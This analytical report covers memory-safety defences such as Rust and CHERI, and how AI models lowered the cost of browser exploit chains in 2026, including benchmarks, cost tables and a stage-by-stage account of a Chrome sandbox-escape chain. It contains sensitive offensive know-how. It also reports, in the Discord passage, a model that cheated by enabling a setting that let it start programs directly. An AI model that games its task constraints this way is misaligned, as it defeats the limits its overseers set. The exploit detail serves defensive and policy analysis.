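| Memory leak in the zstd package | A corrupt file | Revealing addresses |
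| CVE-2025-48530 | An image | First stage, if it had shipped and the allocator hadn't blocked it |
| CVE-2025-68260 | Probably an app on the device | Last stage, if an attacker could get more than a crash |

AI also makes the reachable flaws easier to find. *rust-in-peace* (Sergei G, August 2026) describes an AI-assisted search of popular Rust packages and some larger programs that confirmed 63 flaws by reproducing them in running software. Two were in Chromium's Rust image code, and three were in software that browsers and other programs use to lay out text. Sergei G estimates that a basic AI check costs a few dollars and takes an evening.

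Many of the 63 flaws, such as panics, slowdowns and ordinary logic errors, are of little use to someone building an exploit chain, so the total is not comparable with Android's count of memory-safety vulnerabilities. The more serious flaws include cases where the program truncates a number and then passes the wrong value to unsafe code, which can let malformed input corrupt memory.

Some flaws were two or three layers below the application, in packages that its developers may hardly know they use. Sergei G points out that a fix there doesn't help until every package above it adopts the new version. Until then, a flaw in a small Rust package can remain a usable n-day in a much larger program.

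Rust also doesn't prevent many logic bugs. corrode's *Idiomatic Rust* discusses an audit of system tools written in Rust in which the largest group of flaws involved file paths. A program checks a path, and an attacker can redirect it before the program uses it. The problem was serious enough that Ubuntu 26.04 kept the older C versions of its commands for copying, moving and deleting files.

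## CHERI processors, from research boards to the first products

Rust protects only code written in Rust, and Watson and colleagues estimate that more than 12 billion lines of open-source C and C++ already exist. CHERI keeps the old code and changes the processor. It comes closer to a hard barrier than memory tagging does, but the first CHERI chips are for small embedded devices, and most work on larger processors is still at the prototype stage.

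### A pointer that carries its own limits

An ordinary pointer is just a number, so code that can produce the right number can use the address. A CHERI capability is twice as long (128 bits on a 64-bit processor). It holds the address, the lower and upper limits of the memory it gives access to, and permissions such as reading, writing or running code. Another bit, the validity tag, marks the capability as genuine. The processor keeps this bit outside ordinary memory, so programs can't write to it directly.

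Suppose a program requests a 64-byte buffer. The allocator returns a capability that covers bytes 0 to 63 and permits reading and writing, but not running code. If the program then tries to read byte 64 or any later byte, the processor compares the address with the upper limit and raises a fault instead of fetching the data.

With memory tagging, byte 70 falls in the 16-byte piece just after the buffer. If tags are random, the read succeeds 1 time in 16, and an attacker who learns the tags can choose a location where it will succeed. CHERI's check doesn't depend on a secret, so repeating the attempt doesn't improve the attacker's odds.

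An attacker might instead try to forge a capability by getting the program to store 16 bytes that imitate one with a useful address and wide limits. But storing ordinary data clears the validity tag for that piece of memory, even if it overwrites only part of a genuine capability, and the processor won't follow a capability without a valid tag. Software can make new capabilities only from ones it already has, and can't give them wider limits or more permissions than the originals have. *CHERI with a Linux on top* (Edge, 2025) describes how the system starts with a single capability for all of memory and derives narrower ones from it.

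This would break the attack in Apple's example of the two kernel records, where the attacker sets a number and the kernel treats it as an address. A number has no validity tag, so the kernel couldn't access memory through it. Leaked addresses also become less useful, because knowing an address doesn't grant access to the memory there.

CHERI can also catch some overruns that stay inside one block, which type separation and memory tagging both miss. If the 16-byte user name and the administrator field belong to the same record, the compiler can give the name its own limits, so that the 17th byte causes a fault. However, some C programs use a pointer to one field to find the start of the whole record, and narrower limits would prevent this, so Watson and colleagues expect the stricter setting to make porting harder.

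### Revocation and what it costs

A capability's limits don't show whether the memory still belongs to the program. In the closed-tab example, the stale capability is genuine and its limits are correct, so the processor would accept it even after the block had been reassigned to another part of the browser. To prevent this, the system has to revoke stale capabilities, which means finding and disabling them before anything reuses the memory.

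CheriBSD, a CHERI version of the FreeBSD operating system, does this with a scheme called Cornucopia Reloaded:

1. When the program frees a block, the allocator puts it in quarantine and doesn't reuse it.
2. When the quarantine reaches a set size, typically a quarter of the memory in use, the system sweeps the program's memory. The validity tags show exactly where the capabilities are.
3. The sweep clears the tag of every capability that points to quarantined memory.
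4. The allocator can then reuse the blocks.

Until the sweep, a stale capability still works, but the attacker can't place a new object in the block it points to. This blocks the usual use-after-free exploit without detecting the error itself. Gülmez, Sturm and colleagues found in *PICASSO* (2026) that the default settings detected none of the use-after-free flaws in a standard test suite. Sweeping after every free detected them all, but *FRESCO* (2026) describes the overhead as prohibitive.

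Even with only occasional sweeps, Gülmez and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 11% on one processor core and 8% on two, with 34% more memory use. A network simulator that requests memory about 130 million times took 3.7 times as long on one core.

Two newer designs let the allocator reuse most freed memory immediately. PICASSO labels each capability with the allocation it came from and keeps a table of which labels are still valid. CHERI-D (Wang, Rugg and colleagues, 2026) stores a small version number with each block and in each capability to it. Freeing the block changes its number, so old capabilities stop working at once. This resembles memory tagging, but the program can't alter the number in a capability, and a block can go through 254 versions before it needs quarantine.

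| Scheme | Average slowdown in the PICASSO tests | Average slowdown in the CHERI-D tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cornucopia Reloaded, one core | 11% | 13.3% |
| PICASSO | 5% | 5.8% |
| CHERI-D | not tested | 1.6% |

Both groups tested their designs on reprogrammable chips running at 25 MHz, a hundredth the speed of a modern server core. The CHERI-D prototype works on only one core and protects only blocks smaller than 4 KB. *CHERI-D Reincarnate*, a September 2026 draft, extends the idea to several cores.

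These slowdowns matter because widespread adoption is rare for security features that slow computers by more than 5% and "incredibly rare" above 10%, according to Microsoft's *An Armful of CHERIs* (2022). Watson and colleagues estimate that CHERI without revocation would slow a mature processor by 2–3%. Adding 8% for Cornucopia Reloaded on two cores gives about 11%, while adding 1.6% for CHERI-D gives about 4–5%. These totals are rough because the measurements come from different hardware, but they suggest that reducing the overhead of revocation could decide whether phone and server makers find CHERI acceptable.

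Revocation also doesn't protect local variables on the stack. The 2023 version of CheriBSD used revocation for ordinary programs but not for its own kernel, and Wang, Rugg and colleagues leave the kernel to future work. A phone with CHERI but no kernel revocation could therefore still be open to a use-after-free at the last stage of an exploit chain.

### Compartments and longer chains

Capabilities can also divide one program into compartments. In an ordinary program, an attacker who takes over an image decoder can usually reach everything else in the same process. With CHERI, the program could give the decoder just two capabilities, one for reading the image file and one for writing the finished picture. An attacker who controlled the decoder would then need another flaw to reach the rest of the program.

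Browsers already isolate code in separate processes, but these add so much overhead that even the best-protected programs tend to have only a handful. Microsoft says that, in the simplest case, creating a CHERI compartment can add as little overhead as requesting a block of memory. A browser could therefore put each decoder in its own compartment, and a kernel could do the same with each driver.

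In the cost model above, a three-stage chain costs $300,000. If compartments add two more stages at the same price per stage, the chain costs $500,000, but AI that halves the cost of each stage would bring the total down to $250,000. Compartments help the defender more if they leave the attacker with so little reachable code that it contains no usable flaw.

Dividing existing software this way is hard. In Microsoft's example, joining two linked lists from different compartments can give one compartment access to memory it should never reach, or make trusted code follow a pointer that an attacker controls. Carl Shaw of the chip designer Codasip, whose talk Edge reports, agreed that dividing the Linux kernel would be "very challenging", though he thought it at least partly achievable. Shaw also cited an analysis of kernel flaws from 2022, which found that memory safety or compartments could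 mitigate 87% of the high-severity ones, though that figure depends on compartments that nobody has yet built for Linux.

### How many real flaws CHERI would stop

Microsoft's security team reviewed all the memory-safety flaws reported to the company in 2019. Joly, ElSherei and Amar (2020) concluded in *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA* that CHERI, together with other mitigations, would have reliably stopped at least two-thirds of them. Microsoft's 2022 article puts the share at about 43% without revocation and almost 70% with it.

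The 2022 article presents these figures as shares of all the vulnerabilities Microsoft received, but the original analysis covered only memory-safety flaws. If memory-safety flaws make up the usual 70% of vulnerabilities, stopping two-thirds of them would stop about 47% of the total.

If CHERI leaves a third of memory-safety flaws usable, an attacker would have to examine about three times as many flaws to find one that works. If the remaining flaws were as easy to exploit as before, each stage of a chain would cost three times as much, an increase smaller than the tenfold saving from AI in the cost model. The remaining flaws are probably harder to exploit, though, because CHERI also removes techniques that attackers rely on after the initial error, such as forging pointers. The estimate counts flaws and doesn't measure this extra difficulty.

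In *A new analysis of CVE vulnerabilities*, Shaw (2026) claims that CHERI would have stopped a real iPhone spyware chain at its first exploit. The slide calls the attack Pegasus but links to Kaspersky's analysis of a different campaign, Operation Triangulation. The slides don't explain how CHERI would have stopped the exploit, and Codasip sells CHERI designs. Even if Shaw is right, the attackers might have found another way to begin the chain.

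### Proofs, attacks and remaining gaps

Besides testing CHERI, researchers have produced machine-checked proofs that the instruction sets of Morello, Arm's experimental CHERI processor, and of an earlier prototype enforce key rules about capabilities. However long an AI searches, it will not find a way around a rule that the proofs cover, provided the chip follows the design and the proofs' assumptions hold.

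The proofs don't cover all the software that issues capabilities. If an allocator sets a capability's limits too wide, the processor will enforce those limits, and the program can access memory it shouldn't. Joly and colleagues wrote exploits against CheriBSD and a CHERI version of WebKit, the browser engine behind Safari, and found several techniques that still allowed memory corruption. Their findings led CHERI's designers to add protection to pointers that control which code runs next. In a separate exercise sponsored by DARPA, the US military research agency, outside testers found two flaws in the trusted software.

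Physical tampering is another way to attack CHERI. Schreyer (2026), in *CHERI under Fault Injection*, simulated attacks that flip a stored bit or make the processor skip a check. One or two precisely placed faults defeated CHERI in every scenario tested, including an overrun and a use-after-free. CHERI's designers explicitly exclude physical attacks from its threat model, and a simulation can place a fault far more precisely than a real attacker could. But some faults don't require physical access. Rowhammer, for example, uses software to flip bits in nearby memory, so Schreyer's result could matter for remote attacks too.

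CHERI also doesn't catch every memory error. It can distinguish a pointer from other data, but it can't distinguish between pointers to different types of record. It doesn't stop a program from reading memory it has never filled, although ordinary software measures can. Calif's Mac exploit used a type confusion and a leak of leftover memory, so CHERI might have missed both flaws. It could still have blocked a later step, particularly if the exploit had to turn a number into a pointer.

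CHERI also doesn't protect against logic bugs or the misuse of legitimate authority. If a program doesn't check whether a user may change the administrator field, it will make the change through a valid capability. An attacker confined to one compartment can also send a harmful request to a more powerful one, and the request will succeed if that compartment doesn't check it properly. Faily (2025) warns in *Biting the CHERI bullet* that CHERI's strength against overruns could create a false sense of security about such flaws.

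When CHERI catches an error, the program usually crashes. On a phone, a crash is much better than a compromise, but in a drone or a vehicle it may be dangerous. Safe Rust prevents many of the same errors before the program runs, so the two approaches complement each other. CHERI could also catch some memory errors in Rust's unsafe sections, and Shaw expects a CHERI version of the Rust compiler.

### Porting software to Morello

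Arm's Morello boards, which began shipping in January 2022, let researchers try CHERI at realistic speeds. Morello is a 2.5 GHz, four-core version of an existing server processor. Its lowest measured slowdown on a standard set of programs was 5.7%, without revocation. Watson and colleagues expect a mature design to do better, partly because Arm had only about a year to prototype Morello. Codasip reports that CHERI slows its X730 processor by less than 5% and adds less than 5% to the chip area.

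Most applications need few changes to run on CHERI. In a 2021 trial, developers adapted desktop software in three staff-months, changing roughly 1,600 of about 6 million lines (0.026%). The FreeBSD kernel needed changes to 1.4% of its lines because kernels manipulate pointers directly.

Browsers are even harder to port. As of 2024, Firefox, Chromium and Chrome's JavaScript engine hadn't been ported, though they could run on Morello without CHERI's protection. JavaScript engines generate machine code while they run, so developers porting them have to change how that code handles pointers. Many exploit chains begin in these engines, so the missing ports matter more than their share of the code suggests.

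Faily followed 15 teams from industry and universities that spent up to a year moving defence software to Morello. One team adapted a library of 216,650 lines by changing 39 lines and adding ten, but even a few edits can take a long time to find. The teams ran into missing packages, outdated instructions and unreliable debuggers, and many had to reduce the scope of their projects. One widely used networking framework at times lost 35% of its throughput, though Faily couldn't tell whether CHERI, the board or porting mistakes caused the loss.

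The teams also found memory errors that other tools had missed. One team suggested testing software on Morello even if it would later run on ordinary processors. CHERI can therefore help defenders find flaws even before consumer devices include it.

### Chips and designs in 2026

The CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (2026) found that adoption is growing but remains mostly in evaluation, prototypes and early pilots. It also found that software is maturing faster than hardware. Most organisations still use reprogrammable chips, development boards or early microcontrollers. The Alliance, an industry and research group, sees the best near-term prospects in embedded systems, telecoms, critical infrastructure, defence and research.

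The British company SCI Semiconductor has made its first ICENI chips, which are CHERI microcontrollers. *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M as Its Memory-Safe Chip Goes From Concept* (Today's Startup News, 2026) reports that SCI has orders for more than £2 million of chips, government contracts worth £7.7 million, and partnerships with Google Research and Microsoft. Chief executive Haydn Povey describes demand as overwhelming and links it to AI's discovery of critical vulnerabilities. The figures appear to come from the company, and by them its government contracts are worth almost four times as much as its orders. In 2024, Watson and colleagues, including one of SCI's founders, expected the company to start shipping late that year.

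CHERI can protect small chips against use-after-free better than it protects larger computers today. SCI's technology comes from CHERIoT, a Microsoft design for embedded devices. When a CHERIoT program loads a capability from memory, the processor disables it if it points to a freed block. Gülmez and colleagues say this suits only devices with little memory, because the processor needs a map of every freed block. The most complete form of CHERI is therefore arriving first on devices that phone and browser exploit chains don't target.

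For larger systems, lowRISC (2026), a British non-profit, released the first version of CHERI-Mocha in March, an open design for a 64-bit processor system that can run Linux. It currently works in simulators and on a reprogrammable board. The project is funded until 2028 but needs more features, verification and tuning, and lowRISC is looking for partners to turn the design into a chip. In August 2025, Codasip's team got a Linux kernel running with capabilities for all its pointers, though the team was still working on basic functions.

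Most current CHERI work is based on RISC-V, an open family of processor instruction sets. A common RISC-V standard for CHERI would let compilers and operating systems support chips from several companies. In April, Finney (2026), in *CHERI Adoption Programme*, listed standardisation among both the five main advances and the five main blockers. The Alliance also described standardisation as incomplete.

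Phones mostly use Arm processors, so a RISC-V standard wouldn't directly bring CHERI to them. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) rated adoption in phones and tablets as unlikely in the near term. Its *CHERI adoption and diffusion research* (2024) explains that CHERI would compete for chip space with features that customers want more, and that phone makers would have to update a huge amount of software. Apple has since given up some chip area for memory tagging, so a security feature can get that space, but tagging requires far fewer changes to existing software than CHERI does.

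The Alliance names Apple, Google and Microsoft among the contributors to CHERI, but its summary includes no commitment from any of them to sell a phone, PC or server with CHERI. Contributing to research is much cheaper than redesigning a product. A phone maker that committed today would face a long chip design cycle, while the cost of finding flaws with AI has been changing within months.

### Scarce chips, weak demand and the case for standards

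The obstacles reinforce each other. Chip makers don't want to build processors that have no software, and developers don't want to adapt software for processors that nobody sells. Customers rarely ask for memory-safe hardware because few know it exists. The Alliance lists scarce production chips, fragmented tools, a skills shortage and limited commercial demand among the main barriers. DSIT concluded that many of the significant barriers are economic.

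*It Is Time to Standardize Principles and Practices for Software Memory Safety* (2025), whose 21 authors include several of CHERI's developers, proposes standardisation as a way to increase demand. It argues that the industry has no agreed, technology-neutral way to specify how memory-safe a product is. Without one, a hospital or ministry can't easily write memory safety into a contract, compare suppliers' claims or check what it has bought. A standard would let buyers ask for a level of protection and leave suppliers to choose between Rust, CHERI, formal proof and other methods. It would also give governments something definite to require or subsidise.

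This argument seems strongest where the government is the buyer. DSIT advised recommending or requiring memory safety in public procurement, with guidance on which methods qualify, and defence departments buy equipment that stays in service for decades. The argument is weaker for phones, because Apple and Google design their own products and don't need a standard to understand what CHERI offers. A loose standard could even slow CHERI's adoption if memory tagging were enough to meet it. The standard would have to distinguish protection that always works from protection that usually works, or suppliers would have little reason to pay for the stronger kind.

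Government money has taken CHERI from university prototypes to working chips. The UK helped pay for Morello and is funding CHERI-Mocha, and DARPA paid for much of the early research. Subsidies can fund a board or a reference design, but a company still has to decide that customers will pay for the finished product. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose reporting rules took effect in September 2026, may help by making insecure products more costly to sell. SCI markets its chips partly on that basis, though manufacturers can comply with the act without CHERI.

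## How the cost of a Chrome exploit chain fell during 2026

No widely used browser runs on CHERI hardware yet, so Chrome relies mostly on software to contain its memory errors. Two barriers separate a web page from the rest of the computer. During 2026, several groups used AI to attack one or both and published what it cost.

### Chrome's two walls

The V8 sandbox is the inner barrier. V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, compiles frequently run code into fast machine code and leaves out checks that seem unnecessary. If it leaves out a check that was needed, a web page may be able to corrupt memory.

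The V8 sandbox limits the damage by keeping most JavaScript objects in a reserved 4 GB region. V8 stores many of the pointers between these objects as offsets within the region, so an attacker who changes an offset can reach other JavaScript objects but nothing outside the region. When an object refers to something outside, V8 stores a table index instead of an address.

The outer barrier is the operating-system sandbox around the whole renderer. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) compares escaping the V8 sandbox to taking over an entire tab, but the attacker is still confined to the renderer. A full chain against Chrome therefore usually needs three flaws: one to corrupt memory in V8, one to escape the V8 sandbox and one to escape the renderer.

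The V8 sandbox also works only if the rest of Chrome treats everything in the region as untrusted. Suppose Chrome measures an image stored there and sets aside memory for the decoded picture. If the attacker changes the image before Chrome decodes it, the decoder may write past the end of that memory. This would corrupt memory outside the region even though V8 itself wrote nothing there.

### Opus 4.6 against Firefox and Discord

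The year's first measurement was made with neither wall in place. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of whether Anthropic's Opus 4.6 could exploit the 22 Firefox vulnerabilities it had found. To pass, the model had to read and write a file on the test machine. It succeeded twice, and all the runs together cost about $4,000, or $2,000 per exploit. *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (2026), by the same researchers, puts the number of runs at about 350. Each run therefore cost about $11, and roughly 0.6% of them succeeded.

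The target was a stripped-down version of Firefox's JavaScript engine, with no sandbox. Ben Asher and colleagues say the browser's full defences would have contained both exploits. None of the five other Claude models they tested produced an exploit.

A month later, Carlini and colleagues repeated the test with Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits, about 90 times as many as Opus 4.6. The count is of successful runs, so many of them may use the same flaw. By April, Mythos Preview had also written an exploit that joined four flaws to escape both the renderer sandbox and the operating-system sandbox of a major browser, which Anthropic didn't name. Only Anthropic and its partners could use the model at that point.

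Also in April, a researcher at the security company Hacktron used Opus 4.6 to write an exploit for Discord, a chat app that contains its own copy of Chrome. The copy was nine major versions out of date, and Discord's main window had no operating-system sandbox. The attack therefore needed only two flaws, both already public: an out-of-bounds access in V8 and a way through the V8 sandbox. According to Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* (2026), the work took a week, $2,283 in model charges and about 20 hours of human help. A real attacker would also have needed a flaw in Discord's website to deliver the exploit.

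Much of the money went on failed attempts, including 27 approaches that Claude tried before the researcher chose a more promising flaw for it. Claude guessed at memory layouts instead of checking them, forgot what it had already tried and rarely recovered from a dead end without help. At one point it cheated by switching on a setting that let it start programs directly.

Hacktron values the 20 hours of human time at about $4,000, almost two-thirds of the $6,283 total. The total was less than the $10,000 that Google offers for a working V8 exploit, even one that uses a known flaw, although Google pays only the first person to break each version.

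### Mythos Preview against the V8 sandbox

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested nine models on 41 known V8 flaws. It kept the V8 sandbox on and gave each model the fix for the flaw, which shows where the error is. Each model had three runs per flaw, with up to 300 turns each. An automatic grader checked how far the model got, from reaching the faulty code to running its own code. The grader changed the memory layout between checks, so an exploit with memorised addresses would fail.

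The table gives the number of flaws on which the five strongest models reached each point without coaching.

| Model | Some control inside V8's region | Some reach outside it | Full code execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The V8 sandbox stopped the four public models almost every time. They gained a foothold inside it 51 times but got further only twice. Mythos Preview escaped the same sandbox in 21 of 35 cases, under the same limit on turns.

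Lee and Brumley also ran the tests with automatic coaching, which told a model to test its work or to keep going when it stopped early. Mythos Preview then reached full code execution on 16 flaws, slightly fewer than without coaching, but including three it had not exploited before. Cheng and colleagues combine the two sets of runs to get a total of 21 flaws out of 41.

The uncoached runs cost an average of $204 each. Three runs on each of 41 flaws therefore cost about $25,000, or $1,400 for each of the 18 flaws exploited. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports a cost of $36,428 for 122 runs, which matches the coached runs alone. Exploiting 21 flaws therefore cost about $61,500 in total, and the last three cost about $12,000 each. The other 20 flaws remained unexploited after about six runs each, so more of the same attempts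 might not have helped much.

The exploits were often good. Lee, who has reported more than 20 browser vulnerabilities, read the transcripts and judged Mythos Preview about as capable as a "fairly competent" browser security researcher. For one flaw, it used a plan that Lee and another expert had dismissed as too complex. Its exploit worked almost every time, unlike the public exploits for the same flaw. That reliability matters to a buyer who may get only one attempt at a target.

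All 41 flaws were public, so some may have been in the models' training data. The benchmark also leaves out finding the flaw and escaping the operating-system sandbox, and a real attacker has to pay for both.

### Switching the defences on in ExploitGym

When Wang and colleagues switched on standard defences in the ExploitGym tests described earlier, 45 of Mythos Preview's 157 exploits still worked, and none of Opus 4.6's 15 did.

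| Target | Flaws | Mythos Preview, defences off | On | GPT-5.5, defences off | On |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 520 | 107 | 25 | 71 | 10 |
| V8 | 185 | 38 | 17 | 27 | 3 |
| Linux kernel | 193 | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 |

The defences in V8, address randomisation and the V8 sandbox, stopped 24 of GPT-5.5's 27 exploits, so someone using that model would need about nine times as many flaws to get the same number of working exploits. Someone using Mythos Preview would need only 2.2 times as many, similar to the 2.3 times estimated for MiraclePtr.

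These multiples may overstate what the defences achieved. Wang and colleagues re-ran only the successful tasks, and a model can fail the second time by chance. In ExploitBench, Mythos Preview typically succeeded in two of three runs on the flaws it could exploit. If the same rate held here, it would have repeated about 25 of its 38 V8 successes with no defences switched on. The defences would then account only for the drop from 25 to 17, which multiplies the number of flaws needed by about 1.5.

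Wang and colleagues' time limit and scoring also understate Mythos Preview's ability. When they gave it six hours, it was still producing new exploits well after the usual two-hour limit, whereas Opus 4.6 had nearly stopped after 30 minutes. The main count excludes 69 tasks in which Mythos Preview broke in through a different flaw from the one it had been given, even though an attacker could use any flaw that works.

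Mythos Preview exploited 44% of the V8 flaws in ExploitBench but only 9% in ExploitGym with defences on. ExploitBench supplied the fix and allowed three runs, while ExploitGym withheld the fix and allowed one. Many of ExploitGym's V8 flaws also came from automated testing, which finds crashes that may be useless in an attack. The share of flaws that an attacker can exploit despite a defence therefore depends heavily on which flaws the attacker starts with.

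Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview tests for both benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, an outside assessment, concludes from a wider set of benchmarks that the model was a big jump in the ability to exploit flaws. However, neither ExploitBench nor ExploitGym tested the operating-system sandbox around Chrome's renderer, so their results can't be used to price a full chain.

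### Similar bills for harder work

*Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit* describes a second attempt in July by Pedhapati, the Hacktron researcher, on a recent version of Chrome. Pedhapati gave three newer models V8's source code and asked them to study recent security fixes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra built an exploit that got through the V8 sandbox in three days, for $1,596.89 and with "limited nudges". The other two models leaked some addresses but then made no progress, and Pedhapati stopped them.

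Pedhapati calls the result a full Chrome chain, but the task didn't include escaping the operating-system sandbox. Hacktron also works with OpenAI, so it isn't a neutral judge of OpenAI's models. Still, the drop in human effort is striking. Sol Ultra delegated large parts of the work to 74 copies of itself, checked its assumptions and usually dropped bad ideas, all of which Opus 4.6 had struggled to do in April.

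| Test | Was the V8 sandbox in the way? | Model charges per exploit | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 on Firefox's engine, March | No, and no other sandbox | $2,000 | Hints at the start |
| Opus 4.6 on Discord, April | Yes | $2,283 | About 20 hours |
| Mythos Preview in ExploitBench, May | Yes | $1,400 | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on recent Chrome, July | Yes | $1,597 | Limited nudges |

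The cost per exploit hardly changed between March and July, but the exploits achieved much more. In March, $2,000 paid for an exploit against an engine with no sandbox. By July, a smaller sum paid for one that crossed the V8 sandbox in recent Chrome, and most of the human work was no longer needed. The two Hacktron figures each come from a single success, so the average cost could be higher.

The cost of using a model doesn't always fall with a new release either. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol rivals Mythos Preview on ExploitBench with about a third as much output text. But *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the AI evaluation company Irregular, found that each success on the company's own tests cost about the same as with GPT-5.5, or slightly more.

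Exploits for known Windows flaws cost about as much. Anthropic gave 21 Windows kernel fixes, without the source code, to Mythos Preview, which built eight exploits that gave a low-privilege account full control of the machine. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) puts the cost at roughly $2,000 each. A V8 exploit and one of these would together cost less than $5,000, but they might not form a working chain, because code confined to Chrome's renderer has less access than an ordinary Windows account. The Windows exploits also work only on machines that haven't installed the fixes.

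Finding new flaws for every part of a chain took longer. Calif, the company behind the Mac exploit, spent three months on a Chrome chain of five flaws with help from Claude, Gemini and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* says three people worked on it part-time and earned $117,000 in rewards from Google. The researcher who found all the flaws had almost no background in browsers. Calif estimates that top firms used to need six months to a year of full-time work for the same result.

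Calif's chain ended in Chrome's graphics process, which has more privileges than the renderer. That process is still restricted, so the chain was not a full one.

### XBOW's full chain in August

XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, built a full Chrome exploit chain between 2 and 7 August. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026), by an XBOW researcher, describes how the chain used three previously unknown flaws to run code outside every sandbox on a Windows computer. The user only had to load a web page. Google confirmed the flaws, fixed them and paid $250,000, its first award for a full chain under rules introduced in April.

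The three flaws were in very different parts of Chrome:

1. An error in one of V8's compilers made separate JavaScript objects share a number that the attacker could change. This gave control of memory throughout V8's 4 GB region.
2. The decoder for animated WebP images relied on old measurements of an image after its contents had changed. This allowed one write outside the region, which got the attack past the V8 sandbox.
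3. Chrome's crash handler, which runs outside the renderer's sandbox, mishandled a failed attempt to read the renderer's memory. The resulting overflow let the attacker run code there.

XBOW split the work among agents, running separate searches in parallel for a V8 flaw, a way out of the V8 sandbox and a way out of the renderer, as well as a broad search for any useful flaw. The agents, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, read source code, tested ideas and built the parts of the chain. People chose the targets, challenged the results, redirected searches and decided which parts to join.

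XBOW also made the parts of its chain interchangeable and prepared spares. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reports that Google already knew about one of the flaws. XBOW replaced that part and kept the rest. Apple argues that losing one step often ruins a whole chain against Memory Integrity Enforcement. If attackers can generally build chains as XBOW did, a fix to one Chrome flaw sets them back much less than losing a whole chain would.

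Google fixed the second of the two flaws with public identifiers on 3 September, 27 days after XBOW finished. The WebP fix came in the same round of updates.

### What the $40,000 leaves out

Dolan-Gavitt estimates from usage logs that the six days cost about $40,000 in model charges, and says that before language models, a full Chrome chain took a team of four about six to nine months. That is 24 to 36 months of one person's work, compared with less than a week for the one researcher who built the August chain with the agents.

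The $40,000 doesn't include the researcher's pay or the months of preparation. The Hacker News reports that XBOW set itself the challenge in January and needed two months for its first full chain. By August, XBOW had a working method, experience with Chrome and its own testing tools, all of which a newcomer with $40,000 would have lacked.

Suppose each person costs an employer $20,000 a month. The old method would then cost $480,000 to $720,000, and the August chain about $45,000, or 11 to 16 times less. Adding two months of work by four people would raise the August chain's cost to about $205,000, only 2.3 to 3.5 times less than the old method. The smaller saving is fairer for a first chain and the larger one for later chains, because a team has to learn the new method only once.

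On the same assumptions, Google's $250,000 award wouldn't have covered the cost of the old method. It is now more than five times the cost of the August chain, and it still covers the cost when the earlier two months are included. This gives more people a reason to attempt a full chain for a legal reward. A supplier selling to criminals at the old price would also make a larger profit.

XBOW has a commercial interest in these comparisons because it sells defenders a way to work at this speed. In its announcement, printed in Chinese as 中央社's *XBOW因發現影響十億使用者的漏洞而獲獎* (2026), its chief executive warns that attackers now work this fast and that defenders must match them. An OpenAI executive also praises the work there. Google's payment is good evidence that the chain worked, but it doesn't confirm the bill or the estimate of six to nine months. Calif's estimate for the old method is similar, though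 Calif also benefits from publicity about AI-assisted hacking.

The price also applies only if the model complies. When Wang and colleagues left OpenAI's normal safety filters on, GPT-5.5 built no exploits, and the filters blocked 88% of attempts before the model took any action. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* says OpenAI and Anthropic restricted this level of ability through special access programmes and limits on their public models. The open-weight models that testers had measured by then were well behind, at about the level of Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Someone without approved access would have had to get round the restrictions or use a much weaker model.

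### Hardening that might have stopped each stage

XBOW attacked Chrome on Windows, where most computers have x86 processors without memory tagging. None of the flaws it exploited was a use-after-free, so MiraclePtr wouldn't have helped either. Other kinds of hardening would probably have stopped parts of the chain.

| Stage | Likely to stop it | Unlikely to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| V8 compiler error | Turning off the compiler; possibly CHERI | Rewriting the compiler in Rust; memory tagging |
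| WebP decoder | Copying the image before measuring it; Rust; CHERI; memory tagging in most cases | The V8 sandbox |
| Crash handler | A sandbox around it; Rust; CHERI; memory tagging in most cases | The renderer's sandbox |

The V8 error is the hardest to prevent. Rust protects the compiler's own memory but doesn't stop the compiler from producing faulty machine code. Memory tagging wouldn't have caught the initial mistake, because the object was still in use. CHERI might have blocked a later step, as with Calif's Mac exploit. Turning off the compiler would remove the faulty code but make JavaScript slower.

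The bugs in the decoder and the crash handler were more familiar, and the length checks in safe Rust would have turned them into crashes. Using a private copy of the image would have prevented the WebP bug even without Rust, because the attacker couldn't have changed the copy between measurement and decoding.

The crash handler seems to have had all three properties that Chrome's Rule of 2 is meant to stop any code from combining. It processed data from a renderer that an attacker might control, it was written in C++ and it ran outside the sandbox. XBOW's chain got past the operating-system sandbox through a more privileged program that accepted data from inside it, not through a failure of the sandbox itself.

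Blocking one of these flaws wouldn't necessarily have stopped XBOW, which had others it could use. To raise the cost of a chain permanently, a defence has to remove most of the usable flaws at one stage of it. Rewriting one decoder doesn't do that if the next one has a similar error, but a rule that Chrome always copies data out of V8's region before trusting it might come close.

### Ladybird, a browser without these walls

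An experiment in April gives an idea of how much work a browser's defenses create for attackers. Ladybird is an unfinished browser that shares no code with Chrome, Safari or Firefox. *RCE in Ladybird* (Dang and Duong, 2026) reports that Calif's Bruce Dang gave Claude the browser's source code and had a working exploit within a few hours. Working on its own, Claude found a use-after-free in C++ code that Ladybird's developers hadn't yet moved to Rust, and wrote the exploit.

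Dang and Duong knew of no earlier published exploit for Ladybird, though they soon learned that another researcher had published one using an earlier form of the same flaw, which the developers had only partly fixed. They think Claude could still apply knowledge of other browsers because fast JavaScript engines tend to store their objects in similar ways. A browser's obscurity therefore protects it less than its users might hope.

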